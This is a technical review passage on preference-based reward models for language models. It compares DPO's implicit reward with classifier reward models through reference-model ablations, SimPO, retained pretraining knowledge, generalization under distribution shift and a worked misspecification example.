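Lambert and colleagues point out that a reference-free score can be normalized in different ways and that a plain sum penalizes length. They do not specify which version they used for the 14 models, but the Chat results suggest a normalized score. In 195 of the 358 Chat pairs, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 DPO model, and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B or Davinci003, older models that usually wrote much shorter answers. A plain sum would get most of those pairs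 wrong, which would push Chat accuracy below 50%. Yet the 11 models that lost accuracy on Chat started at 86% or more and lost at most 16 points. If the scores were averages per token, length does not explain the large losses on Chat Hard and Safety either, and the reference model removes something besides a length penalty.

Reasoning is the exception. Lambert and colleagues note that the correct and faulty code in these pairs often differ by only one or two tokens, so length and phrasing can do little to distort the comparison. The policy's own probabilities spotted the errors slightly better than the log-ratio did, and 13.7 points better for one model, Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO. On these pairs, subtracting the reference model apparently discards some useful information about which code is right.

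### Subtracting the wrong model

Lambert and colleagues also tried a "wrong" reference model, one similar to the right one but built on a different base model. They report that accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing, which is 50% on their benchmark. They mention this in one sentence, without figures or model names, so it deserves less weight than the results for the 14 models. If it holds up, a wrong reference model was worse than none, since the 14 models still averaged about 63% without one.

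A short calculation shows how this can happen. If $\pi_{\text{wrong}}$ is the other model, the score becomes

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{wrong}}(y|x)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{wrong}}(y|x)}.$$

The last term measures how much two models with unrelated training histories differ on this answer. Even small differences add up over a long text if they go in the same direction. A difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens, whereas the implicit rewards of the two answers in the example above differed by 1.

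A similar model would also assign high probability to short answers, fluent sentences and stock phrases, so subtracting its log-probability should remove those general effects about as well as subtracting the right model's. If removing them were enough, the wrong reference model should have worked reasonably well. Instead, the log-ratio seems to need the exact model from which training started, because only that model cancels the policy's peculiarities and leaves the change that training made.

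Researchers often cannot be sure they have the right reference model. Lambert and colleagues note that the documentation of some DPO models is unclear about which one the developers used. Their examples are Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen chat models, whose developers disclose little more than that they used DPO. The reference model could be the raw pretrained model or a version already trained to follow instructions, and the choice changes the score.

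The Qwen results may come from a wrong guess about the reference model. With the reference model, three Qwen1.5 chat models scored only 54% to 62% on Chat, where most DPO models scored above 85%. Without it, they gained 25 to 36 points. They are the only models in the table that gained on Chat, and the mean change would be −8.8 points instead of −0.3 if they were excluded. But a wrong guess is only one possible reason. The same models were among the best on Chat Hard with the reference model and lost about 30 points there without it, so the reference model cannot have been entirely wrong. Their preference data may have taught them to favor plainer answers, which would hurt on Chat, where the better answer is usually the fuller one.

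### Why the ablations do not explain the lead over classifiers

DPO training fits the log-ratio to the preference pairs. The policy's own log-probability appears in the loss only with the reference model's subtracted from it, so dropping the reference model after training leaves a score that was never fit to those pairs. This explains why the score is less accurate without the reference model, but not why one reward model is more accurate than another.

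Without the reference model, the implicit reward includes the policy's inherited preferences, and its score on Nectar falls from 58.8% to 44.6%. A classifier never has this problem because it does not add up log-probabilities. The drop shows that the implicit reward needs the reference model, but it does not explain why the implicit reward with the reference model scored higher than the classifier's 54.1%.

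The argument that the division "leaves what the preference data added" also applies to classifiers. If a classifier's scoring layer starts at zero, every answer scores zero before training, as with the implicit reward, and any later preference comes from training on the pairs. Classifiers usually start with small random weights instead, which add some noise but no preference for fluent or short text. So this property cannot set the implicit reward apart. The ceiling on predictable tokens could, since classifiers have nothing like it, but none of the ablations test it.

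The style results from RM-Bench are also hard to explain by the reference model. All four DPO models had the same reference model, yet their style preferences differed widely. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities can cancel a style preference that existed before DPO, but not one learned from the preference pairs.

Nectar and Chatbot Arena have the largest drops in accuracy without the reference model and the largest leads over the classifiers with it. The correlation between drop and lead across the four datasets is about 0.66. But both are calculated using the accuracy with the reference model, so a high value of that accuracy raises both. Even without this problem, four datasets would be too few to support the hypothesis.

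Liu and colleagues also did not report how well Tülu 2 13B ranks the answers by its own log-probabilities. Without this simple baseline, the reference-free accuracy of 54.4% on HH-RLHF could mean that DPO improved a poor scorer or damaged a decent one.

### Removing the reference model from training too

A fairer test would leave the reference model out of training as well as scoring, so that the policy learns to rank answers without it. One widely used method does this. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe it as background to their own. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) replaces the implicit reward with the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant:

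$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y|x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Its motivation is partly practical, since DPO has to keep a second model in memory during training. According to Fan and colleagues, simply deleting the reference model from DPO fails because chosen and rejected answers often differ in length and the longer one gets a much larger negative sum. Dividing by length corrects for this.

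In the example with 20 and 200 tokens, both answers have an average log-probability of exactly −1 per token, so SimPO gives them the same reward. Averaging removes the length penalty as thoroughly as the reference model does, but it cannot remove a starting model's preference for common phrasing or a popular mistake. SimPO's training has to overcome those preferences wherever they conflict with the labels.

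The loss shows how it does so. SimPO requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_r) - \gamma\big).$$

In DPO every pair begins with a reward difference of zero, so every pair has the same weight of 0.5 in the first update. In SimPO the starting model already prefers one answer in most pairs. If the chosen answer leads by 0.5 per token, the pair's weight, ignoring the margin, is about 0.08 with $\beta = 5$ and 0.007 with $\beta = 10$. Fan and colleagues describe this as a filter that largely ignores pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap. The pairs it ranks incorrectly by a wide gap have the most influence, and Fan and colleagues warn that they can severely disrupt training. The reference model in DPO prevents this at the start by giving all pairs the same weight.

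This seems to make SimPO sensitive to its settings. Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with SimPO and had GPT-4 judge the results. On data where the chosen and rejected answers had similar rewards, the win rate was 3.2% with a margin of 6, 46.9% with a margin of 3 and 49.5% with a margin of 1. On data with large reward gaps, the same margins gave about 31%, 31% and 30%. DPO also needed careful tuning, despite having a reference model. In earlier results that they reproduce, its win rate on the large-gap data rose from 7% to 31% as $\beta$ went from 0.1 to 0.5, while on the small-gap data it fell from 43% to 33%.

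Fan and colleagues' own method, ξ-DPO, also works without a reference model. It divides the difference between the two per-token averages by the absolute value of their sum, which keeps the result between −1 and 1 and removes $\beta$. They report that it substantially outperforms existing preference optimization methods across several benchmarks, so leaving out the reference model does not prevent good training. Other researchers have put the reference model back in AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO that uses it to adjust the margin. Fan and colleagues criticize AlphaDPO for the extra computation.

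These results show that a reference-free reward can be trained, so it can be compared directly with the implicit reward on RM-Bench. They do not show whether it would match the implicit reward there, because they measure how well the trained models write. A policy can write good answers and still rank other models' answers poorly.

### An experiment that could decide it

The comparison would start from one instruction-following model and train a classifier, a DPO policy and a SimPO policy on the same preference pairs. All three would need equal tuning and several runs with different random seeds, because the classifiers in the RM-Bench comparison may have been undertrained. Each policy would then score answers with the reward it was trained on. Normal accuracy would be the most informative result, because style cannot help there and DPO led on that measure on all four datasets.

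If SimPO's reward beat the classifier by as much as DPO's did, the reference model would not be the source of the advantage. The source would more likely be something the two policies share and the classifier lacks, such as a score built from the probabilities of individual tokens. If SimPO's reward fell to the classifier's level while DPO's stayed ahead, that would support the hypothesis. Even then, the reference model could be helping by giving all pairs equal weight at the start of training, rather than by being subtracted from the final score.

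A further DPO run could separate those two roles. It would start from the same model but subtract a different model's probabilities in both the loss and the scoring. The pairs would then begin with unequal weights, but the policy would learn to correct for that reference model. If the resulting score did as well as ordinary DPO's, the near-random result with a wrong reference model would reflect only a mismatch between training and scoring. If it did much worse, that would be evidence that subtracting the starting model's own probabilities matters in itself.

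## Retained language knowledge as the explanation

The implicit reward might also rank answers better than a classifier because it still uses what the policy learned about language and facts in pretraining, when it was trained to predict ordinary text. After DPO, the policy still has the output layer that predicts the next token, which a classifier lacks. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but there is a good case for it.

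### What a classifier gives up

One example Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o of how to insert an error is a sentence that describes the theory of relativity as "developed by Isaac Newton". A language model trained on some physics text gives "Albert" a high probability after "developed by" and "Isaac" a low one. It has learned this before training on any preference pair, and the DPO policy's score includes a term for the position where the error occurs.

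A classifier reads the same words but computes its score only at the end of the answer. Pretraining shaped the last hidden state to predict what comes next, and a false name 300 tokens earlier usually has little bearing on that. Preference training would have to teach the network to carry evidence of the error to the end of the text, and a few tens of thousands of pairs may not be enough. Length and formatting are probably much easier to read from the last state. Once the classifier has used them to reduce its loss, the remaining loss provides only a weak gradient for learning about facts.

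A difficulty for this argument is that the reference model has the same knowledge as the policy. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities cancels that knowledge, so pretraining can affect the score only through what DPO changes.

A short calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose that DPO makes the policy slightly more confident in its own predictions, so that a token with probability $p$ under the reference model now has a probability proportional to $p^{1+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the token adds approximately

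$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \approx \varepsilon\,(\log p + H)$$

to the log-ratio. Here $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the possible next tokens, which measures how uncertain the model is at that point. A token that is more predictable than average raises the score, and a surprising one lowers it.

For example, suppose the reference model gives "Albert" a probability of 0.90, "the" 0.08 and "Isaac" 0.02. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, "Albert" adds 0.02 to the log-ratio and "Isaac" subtracts 0.36. The score penalizes the false name even though it subtracts the reference model's log-probability.

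The same mechanism would do harm wherever the starting model is wrong. In the invented Schrödinger's cat example earlier, the reference model preferred "entanglement" to "superposition", and a more confident policy would prefer it more strongly. Nobody has reported whether DPO changed the four policies in the RM-Bench comparison in this way, so the calculation shows only that retained knowledge could survive the subtraction.

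### Where the lead over classifiers lies

If retained language knowledge explains DPO's lead over the classifier, the lead should be largest where the language model's own predictions are most likely to reveal an error. RM-Bench allows a rough check because its domains contain different kinds of errors. The table lists Normal accuracy, where both answers have the same style, for DPO first and then the classifier. The safety figures average the benchmark's two kinds of safety prompt.

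| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 71.0 / 59.7 | 50.6 / 56.3 | 53.2 / 50.7 | 77.1 / 78.7 |
| StackExchange | 73.4 / 67.2 | 50.1 / 51.2 | 54.5 / 53.7 | 73.8 / 69.2 |
| Nectar | 63.6 / 48.1 | 53.3 / 47.8 | 52.9 / 49.1 | 87.5 / 77.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 76.1 / 54.3 | 53.8 / 50.9 | 48.8 / 50.6 | 62.0 / 61.2 |
| **Mean lead of DPO** | **+13.7** | **+0.4** | **+1.4** | **+3.5** |

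Nearly three quarters of DPO's total lead comes from chat. The errors in chat are mostly swapped facts, such as a nonexistent third ligament in the knee. In code, all eight models are within 5 points of guessing. In math, DPO leads on two datasets and trails on the other two. If each chat prompt counts as one observation, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points, so DPO's 6.2-point lead on StackExchange could be chance. Its leads on the other three chat datasets (11.3, 15.5 and 21.9 points) are less likely to be.

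This pattern fits the hypothesis. The wrong math and code answers are GPT-4o's own failed attempts, so their individual sentences and lines tend to look as natural as those in correct answers. One task asks for a Python function that rounds 14.5 up to 15. The wrong answer calls the built-in `round` function, which returns 14, and includes a confident but false remark that it rounds halves away from zero. The wrong code is shorter and more familiar than the right code, so a model that scores text by its likelihood would not be expected to score it lower.

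A preference for short answers, which would help slightly in chat, does not explain these results. The Chatbot Arena policy has the highest Normal accuracy in chat even though it strongly favors elaborate answers. It ranked only 22.0% of chat pairs correctly when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

The way the benchmark's errors were made is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. GPT-4o produced the wrong chat answers by corrupting good ones, and a corrupted sentence may contain an unusual combination of words. A score that penalizes odd wording would catch many of these errors without any knowledge of what is true. Wrong answers that repeat a popular misconception would distinguish factual knowledge from sensitivity to wording, because the false version is the familiar one, but RM-Bench has no such category.

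The classifiers trained on Nectar and Chatbot Arena are close to guessing in chat, but this may also be simply because they were undertrained, as the update counts suggest. Another classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reaches 80.0% Normal accuracy on the same chat pairs, above all four DPO models. It has a newer base model and different training data, so the comparison is not matched, but it shows that a classifier can learn to spot swapped facts. At most, retained knowledge would make that easier to learn from limited data.

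### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Statisticians have long compared discriminative and generative classifiers. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely label. In a 2001 paper, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, with naive Bayes, a generative one. Naive Bayes approached its best accuracy with fewer examples, but logistic regression was usually more accurate when there were many.

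Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) revisited the comparison with modern neural networks in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, very few men are blond. A network can therefore do well by treating "man" as evidence against blond hair, but it then fails on blond men.

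For text, Li and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on online comments, each preceded by a special token that labeled it toxic or not toxic. To classify a new comment, they picked the label that made the comment more probable under the model. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, and picked the label that let the model remove noise most accurately. They chose all settings by accuracy on familiar data, without using knowledge of the shortcut.

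The table compares these models with standard discriminative classifiers. "Shifted" accuracy is measured on the group of examples where the model does worst, on data from a new source, or both.

| Benchmark | Familiar data, standard | Familiar data, generative | Shifted data, standard | Shifted data, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (photographs) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
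| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on shifted data in all five cases, but the margin was sometimes smaller against stronger competitors. On CelebA, a discriminative classifier trained on rebalanced data reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative one. On CivilComments, the only text benchmark, the generative classifier gained 8 points on the worst group but lost nearly 11 on familiar data.

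Li and colleagues attribute the gains to a steadier learning signal. Once a discriminative classifier gets most examples right by using a shortcut, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so they have little further effect on training. A generative classifier can always raise the probability of a comment a little more, so every example keeps contributing. Measurements on CivilComments support this explanation. The gradient (the size of the correction) from the majority of examples quickly vanished for the discriminative model but rose slightly for the generative one.

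In one simulation, the gains also depended on how noisy the reliable feature was. The data had one reliable feature, one shortcut and about a thousand features of pure noise, and the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples. But when Li and colleagues made the reliable feature four times noisier, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and shifted data. Reward models could easily face this second situation, because people often choose wrong answers they like, so correctness is a noisy guide to the preference label.

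### How far the comparison carries over to DPO

A true generative classifier for preferences would train one language model on chosen answers and another on rejected ones. By Bayes' rule, its score for an answer would be

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{chosen})}{p(y \mid x, \text{rejected})},$$

apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward has the same shape, a log-ratio of two language models' probabilities for the whole answer.

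The two are trained differently. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, a discriminative loss that depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. A policy can therefore lower the loss using any feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected answers, without modeling the rest of the text. As with a classifier, the gradient also shrinks once the chosen answer scores clearly higher, even if it does so only because it is longer. DPO therefore lacks the mechanism behind the results of Li and colleagues.

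In one of their controls, they moved the label token from the start of each comment to the end, so that the network learned to predict the text and then classify it. Being able to model text did not protect this network from shortcuts. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same network without text prediction and 61.4% for the generative classifier.

However, that network started from random weights and had no earlier knowledge to retain, whereas a DPO policy starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text. The case for retained knowledge therefore depends on the knowledge in that starting model and how much of it survives preference training.

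### A classifier that keeps its output layer

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested something close to this. They kept the language model's output layer and added a scoring layer beside it, so that both read the same hidden states. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

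where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual classifier loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is small when the output layer gives the chosen answers a high probability. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the text loss has a small weight. Its purpose is to stop preference training from damaging what the hidden states already encode. The model still computes its score with the scoring layer, at the end of the answer, and does not use the next-token probabilities for this.

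The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on different amounts of preference data from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two other sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. For comparison, they also trained a plain classifier and a "frozen" one, in which only the scoring layer could change.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
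|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen classifier | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| | Plain classifier | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | Classifier with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen classifier | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Plain classifier | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | Classifier with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen classifier | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Plain classifier | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
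| | Classifier with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The text loss helped in every column, and it helped most on HHH-Alignment, where the test data differ from the training data. The reason seems to be that ordinary training damaged something useful in the language model. With 8,000 pairs, it scored 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment than the frozen classifier, which leaves the language model untouched. But the frozen classifier hardly improved with more data and was far behind with 400,000 pairs, so pretrained knowledge was not enough to judge answers well until training had adapted it.

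The text loss may also work partly by limiting overfitting in general. Yang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 40,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, where the text loss raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 78.4%. On the Reasoning pairs, it raised accuracy from the plain classifier's 57.9% to 78.6%. Label smoothing, a standard technique that penalizes overconfident scores and involves no text prediction, did slightly better there, at 79.7%. But label smoothing was less reliable outside Reasoning. On Safety, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 67.5%, while the text loss raised it to 83.6%.

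The group's largest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, has a Hard accuracy of 48.6% in RM-Bench. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a plain classifier from other researchers, has 43.3%. It is a good baseline because, as Yang and colleagues note, it has the same base model and training data. Another of the group's Llama 3 models, with 45.1%, is a worse baseline because the group made it by training the text-loss model further on a different preference dataset, according to *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft*, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

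The last two columns of the next table apply the earlier split into a correctness signal and a style pull to the published accuracies.

| Llama 3 8B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness signal | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier (FsfairX) | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Classifier with text loss | 83.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Text-loss model, frozen, with a new scoring layer | 82.2 | 71.5 | 48.4 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
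| Text-loss model, trained further | 86.2 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Compared with the fair baseline, the text loss weakened the preference for elaborate answers but did not change the correctness signal. DPO's advantage over the matched classifiers was nearly the opposite, with a stronger correctness signal on all four datasets and no consistent improvement in style. The two also differ in which domains they help most. The text loss raised Hard accuracy by 7.6 points in math and 7.0 in code but only 3.6 in chat, and it raised Normal accuracy in chat by 1.1 points, compared with DPO's average lead of 13.7. In math, Easy accuracy fell by 9.6 points and Normal accuracy stayed the same, so the text loss there mainly changed the model's style preference.

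For the model in the third row, the group describes on Hugging Face how it froze the text-loss model's weights and trained only a new linear scoring layer on the preference pairs. The result is an ordinary classifier in form, but its Hard accuracy is almost as high, at 48.4%. The benefit of the text loss is therefore preserved in the hidden states, where any classifier can use it. In the last row, further training on new preference pairs reversed most of the gain in style. The four rows come from single training runs by two groups, so differences of a point or two mean little.

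These experiments support the modest hypothesis that preference training damages useful pretrained features and that protecting them makes a reward model generalize better. They do not test the stronger claim that DPO's advantage comes from scoring through next-token probabilities.

### Classifiers also inherit from pretraining

A classifier loses only the output layer, and a recent experiment shows how much the pretrained layers below it carry over.

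Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The underlying language models' own probabilities had the same split before any instruction training.

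Christian and colleagues then trained their own classifiers from one Llama and one Gemma model with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed early in training and then stabilized without closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. The classifiers in the matched RM-Bench comparison were trained on at most 60,908 pairs, so they probably still retained much from their base model. If so, the DPO policies' stronger correctness signal cannot come simply from pretrained knowledge that the classifiers lack. The remaining possibility is that the policies can use pretrained knowledge more directly, at the word where an error occurs.

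A model that retains its pretrained knowledge also retains its biases. Christian and colleagues tested the Gemma- and Llama-based models of Yang and colleagues, which keep the output layer, and found a striking gap between them even after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. They suggest that the text loss may be the reason but did not run the experiment that would test this. Protecting pretrained features may prevent preference data from correcting them.

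An implicit reward is partly protected against this because the base model's initial leanings cancel, but they would return if the policy merely grew more confident. Christian and colleagues did not test DPO-trained policies, but they did use the log-ratio between a Llama and a Gemma model as a reward. Tokens that neither model would ever write got extreme scores, because one tiny probability can be many times larger than another. The researchers fixed this by multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for that token. The standard implicit reward has no such correction, so a few unlikely tokens can have a large effect on an answer's score.

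### Reward models that answer "Yes"

A newer kind of reward model keeps the language model's output layer and uses it to produce the score. Developers give the model the prompt and the answer, ask whether the answer is good, and take the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Razin and colleagues call this an explicit generative reward model. It retains everything that a classifier discards, but it produces only one score, after processing the whole answer.

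The main conclusions about ordinary classifiers also held when a reward model that keeps the output layer was compared with implicit rewards. Keeping that layer therefore does not by itself make a reward model behave like a DPO policy. The more important difference seems to be whether the score comes from one judgment at the end or from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

The policy can penalize a false name where it occurs because it scores an answer by its exact tokens. But Razin and colleagues show that, for the same reason, training that raises the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. A true statement in unfamiliar words can then receive a lower reward than a false one in familiar words.

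Some researchers also see the policy's ability to write as a disadvantage. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO generalizes less well because it learns to generate good answers, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones. Razin and colleagues tested that idea on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general.

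The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on pairs of valid and invalid routes, starting from the small model Pythia-1B. The policy never wrote a valid route, but it could still recognize them. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the classifier. Remembered facts are unlikely to have helped, since the researchers created the puzzles for the experiment, so an implicit reward can match a classifier without retained knowledge of the world.

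## The case that classifiers generalize better

The implicit reward matched the classifier on the route puzzles, where the training and test pairs came from the same generator. In practice, reward models rarely score data so similar to their training data. During RLHF, they score answers from a policy that keeps changing, often on prompts unlike those in the preference data. The best evidence against implicit rewards comes from tests under this kind of distribution shift.

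### Level on familiar data, behind on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit reward models and classifiers on the same preference pairs. They used three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), three training sets (Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback) and three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 27 runs of each kind. Every reward model then ranked held-out pairs from its own training set and pairs from five other sources: the other two training sets, Nectar, WebGPT (in which people compared answers to questions from a Reddit forum) and a set of comparisons between summaries.

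Lin and colleagues tuned both kinds of model. They tried several learning rates and numbers of passes through the data for each, plus three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and kept the settings with the best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. For the models in the RM-Bench comparison, Ivison and colleagues had tuned only DPO.

| Model | Training data | Familiar, implicit | Familiar, classifier | Unfamiliar, implicit | Unfamiliar, classifier |
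|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Chatbot Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
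| | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On familiar data, the classifier beat the implicit reward in 52% of runs, which is about even. On unfamiliar data it won in over 90% of runs, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. The contrast is clearest for Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, where the implicit reward led the classifier by 3.6 points on held-out HH-RLHF pairs but trailed it by 2.0 on the other sources.

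The classifier leads less consistently than readers might infer from "over 90%". The 52% equals 14 of 27, so each run seems to count once, presumably by its average over the five unfamiliar sets. Lin and colleagues list results on individual test sets only for Gemma-2B, where the classifier scored higher in 11 of 15 comparisons. Its mean lead in those comparisons is 2.1 points, while the table above gives 3.7 for the same model, and the paper does not explain the difference.

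Lin and colleagues ran two further experiments with Gemma-2B to test shifts in prompts and answers separately. In the first, they trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same labelers, so only the prompts changed. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 labeled. The classifier was more accurate than the implicit reward in both experiments.

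They also checked whether the better scorer trains a better policy. After one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, the Gemma-2B policy wrote eight answers to each of a new set of prompts. A reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair for another round of DPO. One version of the experiment used a classifier as the scorer, and the other used the first policy's implicit reward. The measure was the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length:

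| Scorer | Before training | After first DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The two extra rounds added 3.8 points with the classifier and 1.0 with the implicit reward. This is close to the direct test missing from the RM-Bench comparison, although it covers one small model and one training set. The implicit reward was also at a disadvantage because it came from the policy that wrote the answers and probably shared that policy's blind spots.

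### Older tests of human preference

RewardBench's Prior Sets section averages accuracy on four older preference datasets: two from Anthropic, one based on Reddit votes and one of summaries from OpenAI. Among the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues list, the eight classifiers score between 71.4% and 75.3% on this section, while the nine DPO models score between 48.4% and 55.7%, close to chance. The DPO models' Safety scores also vary more, from 65.8% to 85.5%, compared with 81.2% to 92.2% for the classifiers.

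The 20-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the models had different training data. Some classifiers on the leaderboard, such as UltraRM-13b, learned from the training portions of the same older datasets. Others, such as the Starling models, did not and still did well. Developers built most of the DPO models as chat assistants, often with labels from a language model instead of people.

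Lin and colleagues' comparison of matched models suggests how much of the gap comes from the kind of reward. Their Gemma-2B classifier, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 58.0% on HH-RLHF pairs and 62.5% on summaries, which are similar to two of the four older sets. A DPO policy trained on the same data scored 56.8% and 60.6%. The classifier led by only 1.2 and 1.9 points, and its own scores were far below 70%. Most of the 20-point gap therefore probably comes from differences in training data.

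Lambert and colleagues give this section half the weight of the others in their final score, partly because it is noisy. People disagree about which answer is better, so accuracy on some of these datasets is capped at 60% to 70%.

### A reward the policy cannot express

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes weaker generalization as the price of DPO's simplicity. Researchers have offered several reasons for it.

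One argument is that DPO must learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognizing them. The route puzzles count against this, and Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A tiny margin is enough for ranking. With $\delta = \beta$ the factor is about 2.7, so a policy that writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts could learn to recognize every correct answer and still write one only about three times in a billion.

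Another reason is misspecification, which means that no setting of a model's parameters matches the truth. DPO computes its reward from the language model's own probabilities, so it cannot represent the right reward if the model cannot represent the right probabilities. Lin and colleagues cite Ziniu Li, Tian Xu and Yang Yu for this argument.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) makes the argument exact. If $r^*$ is the true reward, DPO picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize

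$$\sum_{(y,y')} n(y,y')\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big)\Big),$$

where $n(y,y')$ is how often the data compare the two answers and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's preference probability is from the true one. If some $\theta$ reproduces $r^*$, DPO finds it and ends up with the same policy as RLHF. If none does, the result depends on which comparisons happen to be common.

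Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 0 for A, −1 for B and 2 for C. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its implicit rewards for A, B and C are 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$. No value of $\theta$ gives the true order, in which C is best and B worst, because B's implicit reward is always halfway between those of A and C.

If the three comparisons are equally common, minimizing the sum gives $\theta \approx 0.74$. This correctly ranks C first but wrongly ranks B above A. If 98% of the comparisons are between A and B, the minimum moves to $\theta \approx -0.89$, and C, the best answer, ranks last. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that picks each answer a third of the time, the trained policy's average reward is then about −0.05, down from 0.33 before training. With enough of the same data, a classifier that could give each answer its own score would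 learn all three rewards. RLHF with those scores would move even this simple policy toward C.

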